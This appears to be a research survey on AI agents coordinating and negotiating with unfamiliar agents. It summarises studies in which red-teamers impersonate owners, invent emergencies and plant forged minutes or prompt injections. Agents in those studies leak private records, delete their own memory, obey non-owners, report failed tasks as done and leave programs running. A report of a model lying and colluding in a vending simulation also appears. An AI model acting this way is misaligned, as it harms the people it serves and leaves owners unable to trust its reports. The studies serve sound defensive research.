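- Remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal, at a cost of 5.
- Turn on a light on Bob's side, at no cost.
- Leave the light off, also at no cost.

Bob then either guesses, earning 10 if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess and gets 0.5. The players could use "light on" to mean cat or dog. Both conventions work equally well, but the players have had no chance to agree on one.

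Suppose Alice uses the light as a signal, Bob makes a guess, and he shares her convention with probability q. The expected reward is 10q − 10(1 − q), or 20q − 10. If Alice removes the wall instead, Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly, so the reward is always 10 − 5 = 5. Signalling is better only if 20q − 10 is more than 5, so q must be above 0.75. If Alice has no idea which convention Bob uses, q is 0.5 and signalling earns nothing on average, which is worse than ending the game for 1. Similarly, Bob should act on a signal only if he thinks his chance of reading it correctly is above 52.5%, and otherwise take the 0.5.

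The prompts described the partner as an independent agent and told the models to aim for a high cross-play score. Many signalled anyway. Gemini 3 Pro always turned the light on for a cat. In one game, it wrote that there was no real reason to prefer this convention, then used it to avoid the penalty for removing the wall. Its partner, GPT-5.2, treated a dog as the natural meaning of the light. When paired with a copy of itself, Gemini earned the full 10 with its convention because q was then 1.

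Several other models, including Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking, turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. Keeping the wall would have been sensible if GPT-5.2 had then used the light consistently to tell its partner which animal it saw, but it always turned the light on. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall in the standard game.

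Letting a model reason for longer had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because with longer reasoning it more often invented a convention and assumed its partner shared it. Hayler and colleagues report a similar decline for Grok 4.1 Fast, although the differences are within the margin of error. Newer models improved with more effort, but by very different amounts. The table shows how often each removed the wall.

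| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Even at high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. A generally more capable model is therefore not necessarily better at working with unfamiliar agents, and a company that upgrades its agent could make it worse at this without noticing.

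Most of these results come from text agents, which choose each action as the game proceeds. The researchers also tested code agents, which write a program for both roles before the game starts. In Cat and Dog, these programs scored 9.75 on average when one program played both roles. The average fell to 2.41 for two programs that the same model had written separately, and to −0.51 for programs from different models, a drop that testing one program in both roles would not reveal.

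Many of the programs chose a convention by putting the words in order and pairing the first animal with the first state of the light. But some put "on" first, while others put "off" first, as 0 comes before 1. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German, so two agents that read the same website in different languages could apply the same rule and get opposite answers.

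Shared habits can help agents coordinate, though. In a modified version of the card game Tiny Hanabi, a safe choice earns 8 if the partner responds sensibly, while a successful signal earns 10 and a failed one can earn nothing. Signalling therefore has the higher average score if its chance of success is above 0.8. Nearly all the programs matched the letter A with card 1 and C with card 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.53 together, more than they would have earned by playing safe. An agent has to judge how likely a stranger is to share a habit, and the models did this badly.

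### A shared principle in every prompt

Hayler and colleagues propose that independent developers add the same short text, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, to their agents' prompts. The text contains no conventions for particular tasks. Their hand-written version is an instruction to avoid actions that depend on a signalling convention with an equally good alternative, or on a division of roles that could just as well be reversed.

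This worked for text agents in Cat and Dog, where Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 earned the safe 5 in every game of every pairing, though each pairing played only five. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games helped much less. The text made serious failures less frequent in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped code agents little except in Cat and Dog and one other game.

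The text can also make agents too cautious. One game repeats a version of Cat and Dog for ten rounds, so the players can settle on a convention early and then use it. Without the text, GPT-5.2 scored about 83 in this game and Grok 4.1 Fast about 96. With it, both scored 50, because they paid to reveal the answer in every round. On the bridge, Grok's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, as each agent waited for the other to go first. In the modified Tiny Hanabi, the code agents' score across models fell from 9.53 to 7.10.

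The researchers also had a language model search for a better text. The text it found is about a third as long as the hand-written one and tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It worked better than the hand-written text for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, even though the search had used only code agents.

An agent can sometimes benefit from the principle alone, without all developers adopting one text, which may seem unrealistic in an open system. If Alice removes the wall, Bob only has to report what he sees, whether or not his developer has heard of coordination-friendly definitions. The principle is not enough in the tunnel, because it cannot determine which of two identical agents should go first.

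### Long tasks and mixed teams

Most business tasks take longer than a guessing game. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, mine, make tools, trade and fight for up to 10,000 steps. Some jobs require several agents to act at the same moment, and others require one agent to begin and another to finish within a short time. The benchmark scores ordinary progress and coordination separately, each as a percentage of the maximum reward.

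The researchers tested 13 models, each in teams of three copies. On the hardest setting, the teams earned about 6% of the total reward on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coordination score, 17.5%, about the same as agents that had trained on the game for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 ranked second in ordinary progress, with 11.8%, but scored only 4.2% in coordination, less than half the coordination score of the much smaller Gemma 4 26B. Three of the researchers played one session and scored 18.9% in coordination after only 455 steps, so the agents' low scores are not simply due to the game being impossible.

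Communication made the largest difference. Switching off messages between agents lowered Gemini's coordination score from 17.5% to 5.3% and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8% to 3.8%, while ordinary progress changed much less. Gemini's messages dealt with timing more often than Gemma's, which is useful because the game may require two agents to strike the same rock at the same time.

Tessera and colleagues then made six teams from different models. All six coordinated worse than the same models had on average in teams of copies, by 3.3 percentage points, though five made slightly more ordinary progress. Coordination also depended on which model had which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0% on coordination when Gemini was the warrior and 8.6% when Gemini was the miner, compared with 11.9% for the same models in teams of copies. This is early evidence, from six teams with mostly ten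 runs each. The results also differ from those in the mazes, where a few mixed pairs did better than copies.

In all three studies, the researchers changed the model but kept the surrounding software nearly the same. The agents in a mixed ALEM team, for example, read observations in the same format and sent messages through the same channel. Agents from two companies would also have different instructions, tools and memory, so they might well find it harder to work together.

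### Keeping track of what a partner is doing

A partner may change course halfway through a task. An agent can try to infer what its partner is doing from the partner's behaviour, which researchers call partner modelling. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) tested this in versions of Overcooked, a video game in which players share a kitchen. The paper's agent, BayesBeliefAgent, assigns a probability to each skill on a list of those its partner might be using, such as chopping or washing up. After each action it observes, it multiplies each skill's probability by how likely the action would be if the partner were using that skill, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

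Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its partner is chopping and a 40% chance that it is washing up. The partner then walks to the sink, which it would do with a probability of 10% if it were chopping and 70% if it were washing up. Multiplying these by the initial probabilities gives 0.06 for chopping and 0.28 for washing up, so the probability of washing up is now 0.28/(0.06 + 0.28), or about 82%.

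The agent also uses these calculations to decide when to change its plan. It interrupts its work and prompts the language model for a new plan only if it had a stable and confident estimate of the partner's skill and the partner's latest actions are very unlikely under that estimate.

Goel and colleagues compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, an earlier LLM agent that does not update its beliefs in this way. In an open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's skill correctly 79% and 78% of the time. But in 41% of the cases that the researchers counted, ProAgent inferred the partner's work correctly and still chose or continued a task that did not complement it, compared with 20% for BayesBeliefAgent. With one group of partners, BayesBeliefAgent made about two new plans per game, while simpler rules for when to replan required between 43 and 169 to earn a similar reward.

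These figures are for agents running on GPT-4o, and a version with GPT-5.2 earned broadly similar rewards. Agents trained for the game still did better in most settings. In a kitchen where neither player could finish a dish alone, all the LLM agents earned almost nothing. The method also depends on a hand-written list of skills and on seeing what the partner does. The insurer's agent usually sees only the messages that the garage's agent sends, so it would have much less information about its partner.

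An agent can also go wrong by misjudging how its partner reasons. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a game where two players earn points only by choosing different options. The simplest agent ignores its partner's reasoning. A level-1 agent assumes its partner is this simplest kind, predicts its choice and picks the other option. A level-2 agent assumes its partner is level-1. Pairs whose levels were one apart earned the maximum of 75 points. Two level-1 agents earned none, because both predicted the same choice and avoided it. In the cooking game Overcooked, pairs of level-1 agents needed about 96 of the 100 available steps on average, while pairs one level apart took between 44 and 51. Reasoning more deeply about a partner is useful only if the depth suits that partner. Mu and colleagues designed an agent that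 estimates its partner's level from earlier moves, but it has no such moves to use when it first meets a stranger.

### When two companies use one word differently

The confusion over rows and columns is an example of semantic divergence, in which two agents use the same expression for different things. Such divergence is hard to detect when the message is valid in both systems. Suppose the insurer and the garage exchange records with a field called "deadline". The garage's agent enters 14 March as the last day the insurer can accept the quote. The insurer's agent reads it as the day by which the car will be ready and tells the customer to collect it then. Both programs accept the record and log a successful exchange. Even if the two firms agree that the field means the end of the repair, one may count until midnight and the other until the garage closes, or they may be in different time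 zones.

If a company's own agents disagree about what a word means, as with "stable" in the previous section, the company can redefine the word for all of them. When the agents belong to two companies, each company has its own definition and may have other systems that depend on it, so neither can resolve the confusion alone.

Two agents can check that they understand each other by using a case in which the possible meanings lead to different answers. Asking "do you understand?" does little good, because both would answer yes. In the maze, asking what lies directly to the right of the start, and what its coordinates are, would expose the confusion at once, while comparing notes on square (1,1) would reveal nothing. The insurer's agent could ask the garage's agent to restate the record as a full sentence, such as "The customer can collect the car from 5 p.m. on 14 March, Sydney time." If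 the garage meant the expiry of the quote, the mistake would probably come out before anyone told the customer.

### Fixed formats or free conversation?

One way to avoid such misunderstandings is to define every message in advance. Developers tried this in the 1990s with formal languages for agents, such as KQML. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, whose standards the first section described, tied the meaning of words to shared dictionaries. According to Davidson and colleagues, these standards relied on agents being cooperative and truthful, and worked poorly in situations their designers had not foreseen. In 1998 the computer scientist Munindar Singh complained that agents from different vendors still could not communicate with each other.

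Davidson and colleagues argue that today's protocols won't be enough for open systems either, because nobody can write a format for every possible situation or force other people's agents to use it. The first reason is stronger. Companies often adopt a standard voluntarily if it brings them business, as the support for A2A suggests. But A2A leaves much of the content to the agents, so two of them can follow it perfectly and still disagree about a deadline.

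Free conversation lets agents deal with situations that no standard covers and correct misunderstandings once they notice them. The drop in ALEM scores without messages and GPT-5's success in the mazes are evidence in its favor. However, weaker models often failed to agree on the basics even when they could write anything, and a company cannot choose the other party's model. Free text also gives a dishonest counterparty more room for prompt injection. None of these experiments compared a fixed format with free conversation on the same task, so they don't show how much reliability a format would add or how much flexibility it would remove.

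A combination of fixed fields and discussion is probably best for most companies. Fixed fields suit values where a mistake would be serious, such as amounts, units, dates and time zones, if each field comes with a definition and an example. The agents can discuss the rest, then restate the full agreement before either side does anything it cannot undo. In the garage marketplace, the operator can publish the definitions and reject records that leave them out. The unknown towing firm may share no format with the insurer, in which case the insurer's agent has to ask about the pick-up point, the currency and the arrival time. If the answers remain unclear, the agent can have an employee phone the firm.

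## What will an agent do or reveal when a stranger asks?

An agent can understand a stranger's message and still do the wrong thing, by obeying an order the stranger had no right to give or by answering a question it should have declined. For example, a garage's agent has a good reason to ask an insurer's agent for a car's registration number, but not to ask for the driver's medical records or tell the insurer's agent to approve a payment. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents often recognised crude attacks but granted requests that sounded like part of the job.

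### Many speakers in one stream of text

Developers train a chat model mainly to help one user. An agent receives many more kinds of text, including its principal's orders, emails from outsiders, web pages and tool results. All of this text reaches the model as a single stream, and the model has to infer who has authority over what.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same words can be information in one situation and a request in another, so an agent needs to know more than who sent a message. Suppose a garage emails an insurer to ask for a customer's phone number. If an employee tells the insurer's agent to summarise the email, the question is just text to summarise, but if the employee tells it to deal with the email, the agent has to decide whether to give out the number.

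Each party also has authority over only certain matters. A customer may change their own phone number but not another customer's. The garage may decide when to start the repair but not how much the insurer pays for it. An agent therefore needs to know what each party may decide, as well as how far to trust them.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of agents dealing with strangers. It describes six agents set up with OpenClaw, a framework for personal agents, each on its own virtual machine. The agents had email, a memory that lasted between conversations, and a shell for running commands on their machines. They talked with people and with each other on Discord, a chat service. Four (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6.

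Each agent had an owner who controlled it. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers, most of them not owners, talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. The set-up was unusually permissive because the agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions, and the team ignored OpenClaw's advice not to give untrusted people direct access to an agent's chat channels.

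The paper describes eleven cases, several of which concern agents that obeyed people who were not their owners. Two agents, Doug and Mira, carried out most of the commands that a researcher who didn't own them gave, such as listing and creating files, although the commands did nothing for their owner. In another case, a researcher complained to an agent named Ash about a lost email, blamed it for a privacy breach and said that time was running out. Ash then sent a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, followed by the full text of nine unrelated ones.

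Jarvis disclosed even more sensitive information. The team had placed a US Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in ordinary emails in the owner's mailbox. Jarvis refused a researcher's direct request for the Social Security number, but when asked for the whole email, it sent everything unredacted. The refusal offered little protection because it depended on the wording of the request and not on what the reply contained.

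In the identity case, a researcher copied the display name of Ash's owner on Discord. Ash noticed this in the channel where it had already been talking with the researcher, because Discord gives every account a permanent ID. In a new private channel, Ash accepted the name without checking the ID. It deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, changed its own name and gave the impostor administrative access. Writing the owner's ID into the agent's permanent instructions would help on Discord, but many other services don't offer a reliable ID.

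After the two weeks had ended, Ash also obeyed an impostor who invented an emergency and named a supposed culprit. It emailed the accusation to its entire contact list, and people were asking about it within minutes.

Another researcher gained influence over Ash more gradually, by persuading it to adopt rules stored in an online document that the researcher could still edit. When the researcher added harmful rules, Ash refused about half the time. The researcher reworded the rules after each refusal, and Ash eventually complied in every case, at one point removing people from the Discord server.

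Appealing to guilt also worked on Ash, which had published the names of six researchers without asking them. One of the researchers rejected every remedy Ash offered. Ash deleted the names from its memory files and then agreed to leave the server, and it stayed only because its owner intervened.

### Reports that did not match what had happened

Some agents also reported success when they had failed. In one case, a researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so with the researcher's approval it reset its email program and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to set up the email program again by hand. In the guilt case, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, then replied to the next person who wrote.

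When asked to monitor a file, Ash also started two programs that would run forever and declared the set-up complete. An owner who reads such a report has no reason to look for programs that are still running. Other agents in a multi-agent system may also act on the false report, as happened with the invented contact list in the AI Village.

In one of the remaining cases, a researcher who was not the owner got Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages for about an hour, which used up computing resources. In another, large attachments disabled the email server that Doug and Mira used. Quinn's replies broke off on politically sensitive subjects, which the researchers traced to the model's provider, not to a stranger. In a successful case, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers.

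### The attempts that failed

The researchers also describe five attempts that did not go as they expected. In one, an agent refused to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents, and refused again when the researcher put the instructions in an image or disguised them as system settings. Ash refused to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had already disclosed private emails, refused to alter them on the server, although it had the technical access.

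The agents Doug and Mira rejected an outsider who claimed to be their real owner and said that someone had stolen the owner's accounts. They were right to reject the claim, but their check was poor. They asked for confirmation through the owner's Discord account, and a thief in control of that account would also have given it. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further support.

In the last attempt, the same researcher asked both agents to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied, even though they ran on the same model. Doug later warned Mira that the requests followed a suspicious pattern, and Mira promised to refuse them. The researchers found no record of this promise in Mira's memory files, so it may have had no lasting effect.

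The agents generally did better when a request looked like an attack than when it looked like an ordinary favour. Shapira and colleagues think this is because agents lack a "stakeholder model", a consistent picture of whom the agent serves, whom else its actions affect, and what it owes each of them. Without one, an agent tends to satisfy whoever wrote most recently or pressed hardest. This explanation fits the cases well, but the study did not test it against others, such as the agents' unusually broad permissions.

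### What a study without failure rates can show

A single successful attempt to make an agent fail proves that the failure is possible, which is useful to a company deciding whether to give an agent both a public chat channel and a shell. Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail, and their results can't be used to do so because they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

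The cases also don't show which model is safer. Most of the serious failures involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, but the researchers did not give every agent the same requests. It is unclear how many of the failures the team would have avoided by following OpenClaw's advice.

Researchers have to repeat fixed tests to estimate how often agents fail. For *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built nearly 3,900 attack tasks and tested several agent frameworks, including OpenClaw, with models as recent as GPT-5.5. Even the most resistant framework, Claude Code, failed in about a quarter of the attacks. The team had refined these attacks in advance, so the figure applies to skilled attackers and is a poor guide to everyday use.

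### When sharing becomes a leak

Whether an agent should reveal information depends on more than whether it is secret. According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. These norms cover who shares what kind of information, about whom, with whom and on what conditions. For instance, a patient's medical details may properly go to a doctor but not to a bank's loan officer.

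Suppose a driver tells the insurer about a neck injury as part of a claim. The insurer's agent may pass this on to the doctor who assesses the injury, but it should not tell the garage, even though the garage is working on the same claim. A filter that blocks all medical information would also block the message to the doctor.

Consumer agents already face such decisions. In *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, Hylak (2026) cites a user who had a personal agent ask a sister's agent for her Netflix code. Hylak would let a roommate's agent ask his agent whether he had recently bought dish soap, but not what his most embarrassing purchase was. Both answers require access to his order history, so permission to read it does not determine which answers his agent may give. Hylak concludes that agents will need something like social skills.

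### Assistants facing outside agents

Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi (2025), in *ConVerse*, tested this kind of judgement with an assistant that arranges travel, insurance or a home purchase for a user. The assistant can look through the user's emails, calendar, and medical and financial records. It talks to an outside agent that offers genuine services but also tries to obtain private information or push the assistant into harmful actions. The outside agent always gives a plausible reason for its requests. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025) reports that if the assistant resists, the outside agent abandons that attempt after a few turns.

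The benchmark has 12 invented users and 864 attacks, of which 611 target privacy and 253 target security. The researchers sorted the private information by how closely it relates to the task:

- Unrelated information, such as a relative's employer when the user is buying a house.
- Related information that the outside agent does not need, such as the dates of past trips when the user is planning a new one.
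- Useful information that the assistant should share only in general terms. An estate agent may need to know that the user wants room for visiting family, but not who visits or how often.

GPT-5 judged whether the private details appeared in the assistant's messages. In the security attacks, the outside agent tried to get the assistant to buy unwanted extras, cancel existing plans, or send damaging emails. The table shows results for travel planning. The last column gives the share of the required plan that each assistant completed during the privacy tests.

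| Model | Successful privacy attacks | Successful security attacks | Plan completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% | 97% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% | 83% |

Gomaa and colleagues conclude that stronger models leak more. The table only partly supports this. Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked little but completed only about two-thirds of each plan. Claude Sonnet 4, however, completed almost as much as GPT-5 and leaked far less, so GPT-5 could probably have done the same work while revealing less.

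Attacks succeeded more often when the information they sought was more closely related to the task. In the insurance tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 58% of the time for unrelated information, 83% for related but unnecessary information, and 94% for details that the assistant should have given only in general terms. Health information leaked in 96% of the insurance attacks that targeted it, compared with 50% in real estate, though the real estate figure is very uncertain because it comes from few attacks.

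These models date from 2025 or earlier. The assistants also had no trusted source for checking whether a provider needed what it asked for. A human assistant could look up the insurer's published requirements, and an agent with access to them might do better than these assistants did.

### Leaks when nobody attacks

Agents also reveal too much to partners that are not trying to trick them. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) tested 4,410 combinations of user, partner and task, such as writing to a landlord or a psychiatrist. Each agent had a memory of about 147 facts about its user. GPT-5 labelled which facts were appropriate to share for each task, so the results depend on its judgement of social norms.

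The researchers tested seven small or medium-sized open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured the share of necessary facts that an agent passed on and the share of inappropriate facts that it revealed in full. In six-turn conversations, Llama 3.1 8B shared 24.5% of the necessary facts and 0.8% of the inappropriate ones, while Qwen3 4B Thinking shared 40.5% and 4.0%. Leakage rose by up to three times from one-turn to six-turn conversations.

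These rates from *Loose Lips* measure the share of all the inappropriate facts in memory that an agent reveals. ConVerse measures how often an attack obtains a particular item, so its much higher rates are not directly comparable. With a hundred inappropriate facts in memory, a rate of 4% would mean that the agent reveals four of them in a single conversation.

Sharma and colleagues found no model that shared much of the necessary information and little of the unnecessary information. They call this link between sharing and leaking a structural feature of current agentic systems, which is a strong claim to base on two model families. The Claude Sonnet 4 results in ConVerse are some evidence against it. Models that reasoned at length before answering also leaked slightly more than their counterparts that didn't. For Qwen3 8B, leakage was 2.2% with reasoning and 1.8% without.

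Agents seem to leak more private information in public settings. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) built a simulated social network on which 2,533 agents, each with a private profile of its user, posted for 25 simulated days. It then tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in copies of the network with varying amounts of content encouraging disclosure. Across the OpenAI models, the rate of privacy violations was 45.3%, compared with 19.95% on an earlier benchmark of single tasks. Even with explicit instructions to protect privacy, leakage stayed above 37.8%.

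The social setting explains only part of the jump from 20% to 45%, because agents on the network could also take up to 50 actions in a run, which gave them many more chances to reveal something than a single reply would. The weak effect of privacy instructions is still a practical concern, since most deployers would try such an instruction first.

*PiSAs* (2026) examined systems in which agents pass information between several users to complete tasks. No arrangement achieved acceptable privacy, even though all the users cooperated and shared the same goals. Dividing the agents' memory mostly moved the violations elsewhere. An insurer that runs one shared agent for several departments could therefore have this problem before any stranger contacts it.

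### The vending machine that gave everything away

The unknown party can also be a person. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's office. Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was told to make a profit and could talk to customers on Slack, according to Willison's *Project Vend*. Employees tried to get it to stock sensitive items, and it mostly resisted. But VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* reports that it also sold products at a loss, offered excessive discounts and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a business.

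Journalists at The Wall Street Journal later gave a machine run by Claudius a much harder test. In long conversations, they persuaded it that giving away snacks was a matter of compliance or a stand against capitalism, and it made everything free. It also approved buying a PlayStation for marketing and a live fish for staff morale. By the end of the first phase, the machine was more than $1,000 in the red, according to *Anthropic's AI vending machine turns communist and gives everything for free*.

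For a second phase of the project, Anthropic added an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash to set goals and approve decisions. The Decoder reported that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and Anthropic found that loss-making weeks largely disappeared across its own machines. But at the newspaper, a reporter showed Claudius forged board minutes suspending Seymour's powers and all profit-making sales. Claudius passed the news on, and the business soon went off course again. An AI supervisor offers little protection if a customer can convince the agents that the supervisor is no longer in charge.

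Claudius was easy to persuade partly because each request came with a reason that a helpful shopkeeper might accept. Later models may have different faults. In July 2026, TechCrunch reported that Claude Opus 5 had lied and colluded in Andon Labs' simulated vending business (story shared by LampLighter, 2026, in *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine*). An agent that pursues profit this hard may be less generous with discounts, but the simulation did not test whether journalists could talk it into giving away its stock.

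### Teaching a model whose instructions come first

Developers try to address the problem of authority by training models to rank sources of instructions, an approach known as the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's order is the system message, then the developer, then the user, then the results of tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the rule mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of source i, starting with the highest-ranked source. At each step:

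- If Bᵢ₋₁ and Cᵢ have any replies in common, Bᵢ is the set of those shared replies.
- If they have none in common, Bᵢ stays the same as Bᵢ₋₁, so the model ignores source i.

Suppose the insurer's developer forbids the agent to reveal home addresses, and an employee asks it to reply to a garage's email in French. The agent can follow both instructions by replying in French without giving a home address. If the garage asks for the registration number, the agent can include it. If the garage asks for the customer's home address, the agent leaves it out because the developer's rule forbids revealing it.

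To train this behaviour, OpenAI's researchers wrote tasks in which a high-ranked message sets a rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model writes lower-ranked messages meant to make the model being trained break the rule, then tests and improves them. A short program checks each answer, and the model being trained is rewarded when it keeps the rule. The tasks are deliberately easy apart from the conflict between messages, so that a failure shows the model ranked the messages badly and not, say, that it is poor at arithmetic.

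The table compares GPT-5 Mini before and after this training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average resistance across 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance in OpenAI's own prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Resistance in CyberSecEval 2, a public test | 88% | 91% |
| Tasks in which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Unsafe behaviour when given a safety policy | 6.6% | 0.7% |
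| Chat answers preferred to those of the older model o1 | 71% | 66% |

The result for human attackers is probably the most informative for an open system, because the attackers could adapt. OpenAI paid 127 people to attack the models and offered bonuses for success. They averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original, but still succeeded less often against the trained model. Having a second copy of the model check the answers lowered their success rate further, to 7.1%.

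The internal test used a fixed set of attacks, so the model may still be vulnerable despite its perfect score. When the researchers trained an automated attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually climbed. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also found that models can give too much weight to a lower-ranked request even after such training. A public-facing agent may meet thousands of strangers, so even a low failure rate can matter.

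### Why a stranger's request still needs an answer

A model could score well in many of these tests by refusing anything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a question about a password that the developer has said is not confidential. When they left these tasks out, the model's average score for answering permitted requests fell from 95% to 83%, and its helpfulness in safety tests fell from 77% to 61%. An insurer's agent that refuses too readily might not tell a garage where to collect the car.

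The opposite fault is to do whatever a stranger asks as long as nobody has forbidden it. Under the ranking rule, a model follows a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level hierarchy that works the same way. But many of the favours that Doug and Mira did for strangers broke no explicit rule, even though they used the owner's computer and money. A ranking prevents such favours only if a higher-ranked instruction also limits whom the agent may serve.

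Ranking also works poorly when the levels don't match the people involved. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a few fixed labels, such as "user" and "tool", are too coarse for agents that take instructions from many sources. The insurer's agent may receive messages from a manager, a customer, a garage and another company's agent through the same inbox. If the software gives them all one label, the model again has to guess each sender's authority from the text. More levels would help only if the software assigned them correctly, and in Ash's case the mistake was accepting an impostor as the owner.

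An agent does better to treat a counterparty's request as information about what the counterparty wants. It can then grant the request if that serves the principal's purpose and suits the setting in which the principal shared the information. The garage needs the registration number to repair the car, so the agent can provide it. The agent should refer the garage's request for a larger payment to someone at the insurer who is authorized to approve it. The deployer can make both decisions easier by listing in advance what each kind of counterparty may receive, what the agent may do for it, and which requests need an employee's approval.

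## How well do agents bargain with parties whose interests differ?

An honest garage can still cost the insurer money by bargaining better than the insurer's agent. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents running on leading models almost always reached a deal and rarely accepted one worse than no deal, but they often let the other side take most of the gain.

### A market run by agents

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent receives a request, such as a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searches for restaurants, asks them about menus and prices, and pays for one of the offers. A restaurant's agent knows its own menu and facilities but not the customer's budget. The researchers also ran the market with contractors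 in place of restaurants, using up to 100 customers and 300 businesses.

The customer's gain from a purchase is V × F − P, where V is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If the items cost $20 on average, V is $40, and an agent that finds them for $18 gains its customer $22. If the customer also required live music and the restaurant has none, F is 0 and the customer loses the $18.

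When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest total gain possible. With an ordinary text search the agents did worse, though the leading models still did better than simply choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. As the list of results grew from 3 businesses to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in this test, so it might have done better at a normal setting.

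The agents also strongly preferred early offers. Every model chose the first of three offers at least 60% of the time, and some always did. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although GPT-4.1 in the contractor market chose the first offer 4.5 times as often as the third (60% against 13.3%). Taking the first acceptable offer does a customer little harm if the later ones are similar. But if most agents do it, businesses gain more from answering quickly than from improving their prices. A garage whose agent sends the insurer a quote within a second could beat a cheaper garage that needs an hour.

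The researchers then let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented customer reviews, warnings about food poisoning at competitors, and two prompt injections of different strength, and compared the results with those for an honest description. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, though the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. The injections often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send every payment to the cheating business. The two smaller models also paid more to businesses with fake awards and reviews.

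### Excuses drawn from Wikipedia

Hand-written attacks only cover tricks that a researcher can think of. In May 2026 some of the same team tried to get around this limit in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026). They had a language model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles and turn each into about 12 bargaining tactics, roughly 30,000 in all. In one tactic, drawn from an article on neural networks, the buyer says that its payment software mathematically cannot pay more than $3 per bean. In another, the buyer cites a "Geneva Coffee Convention" that caps the price at $2.

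The seller has ten coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns to agree. If they trade n beans at price p, the seller gains n(p − 4) and the buyer gains n(8 − p). Their combined gain is 4n, so the price only determines how they divide it. Any price between $4 and $8 leaves both better off than walking away.

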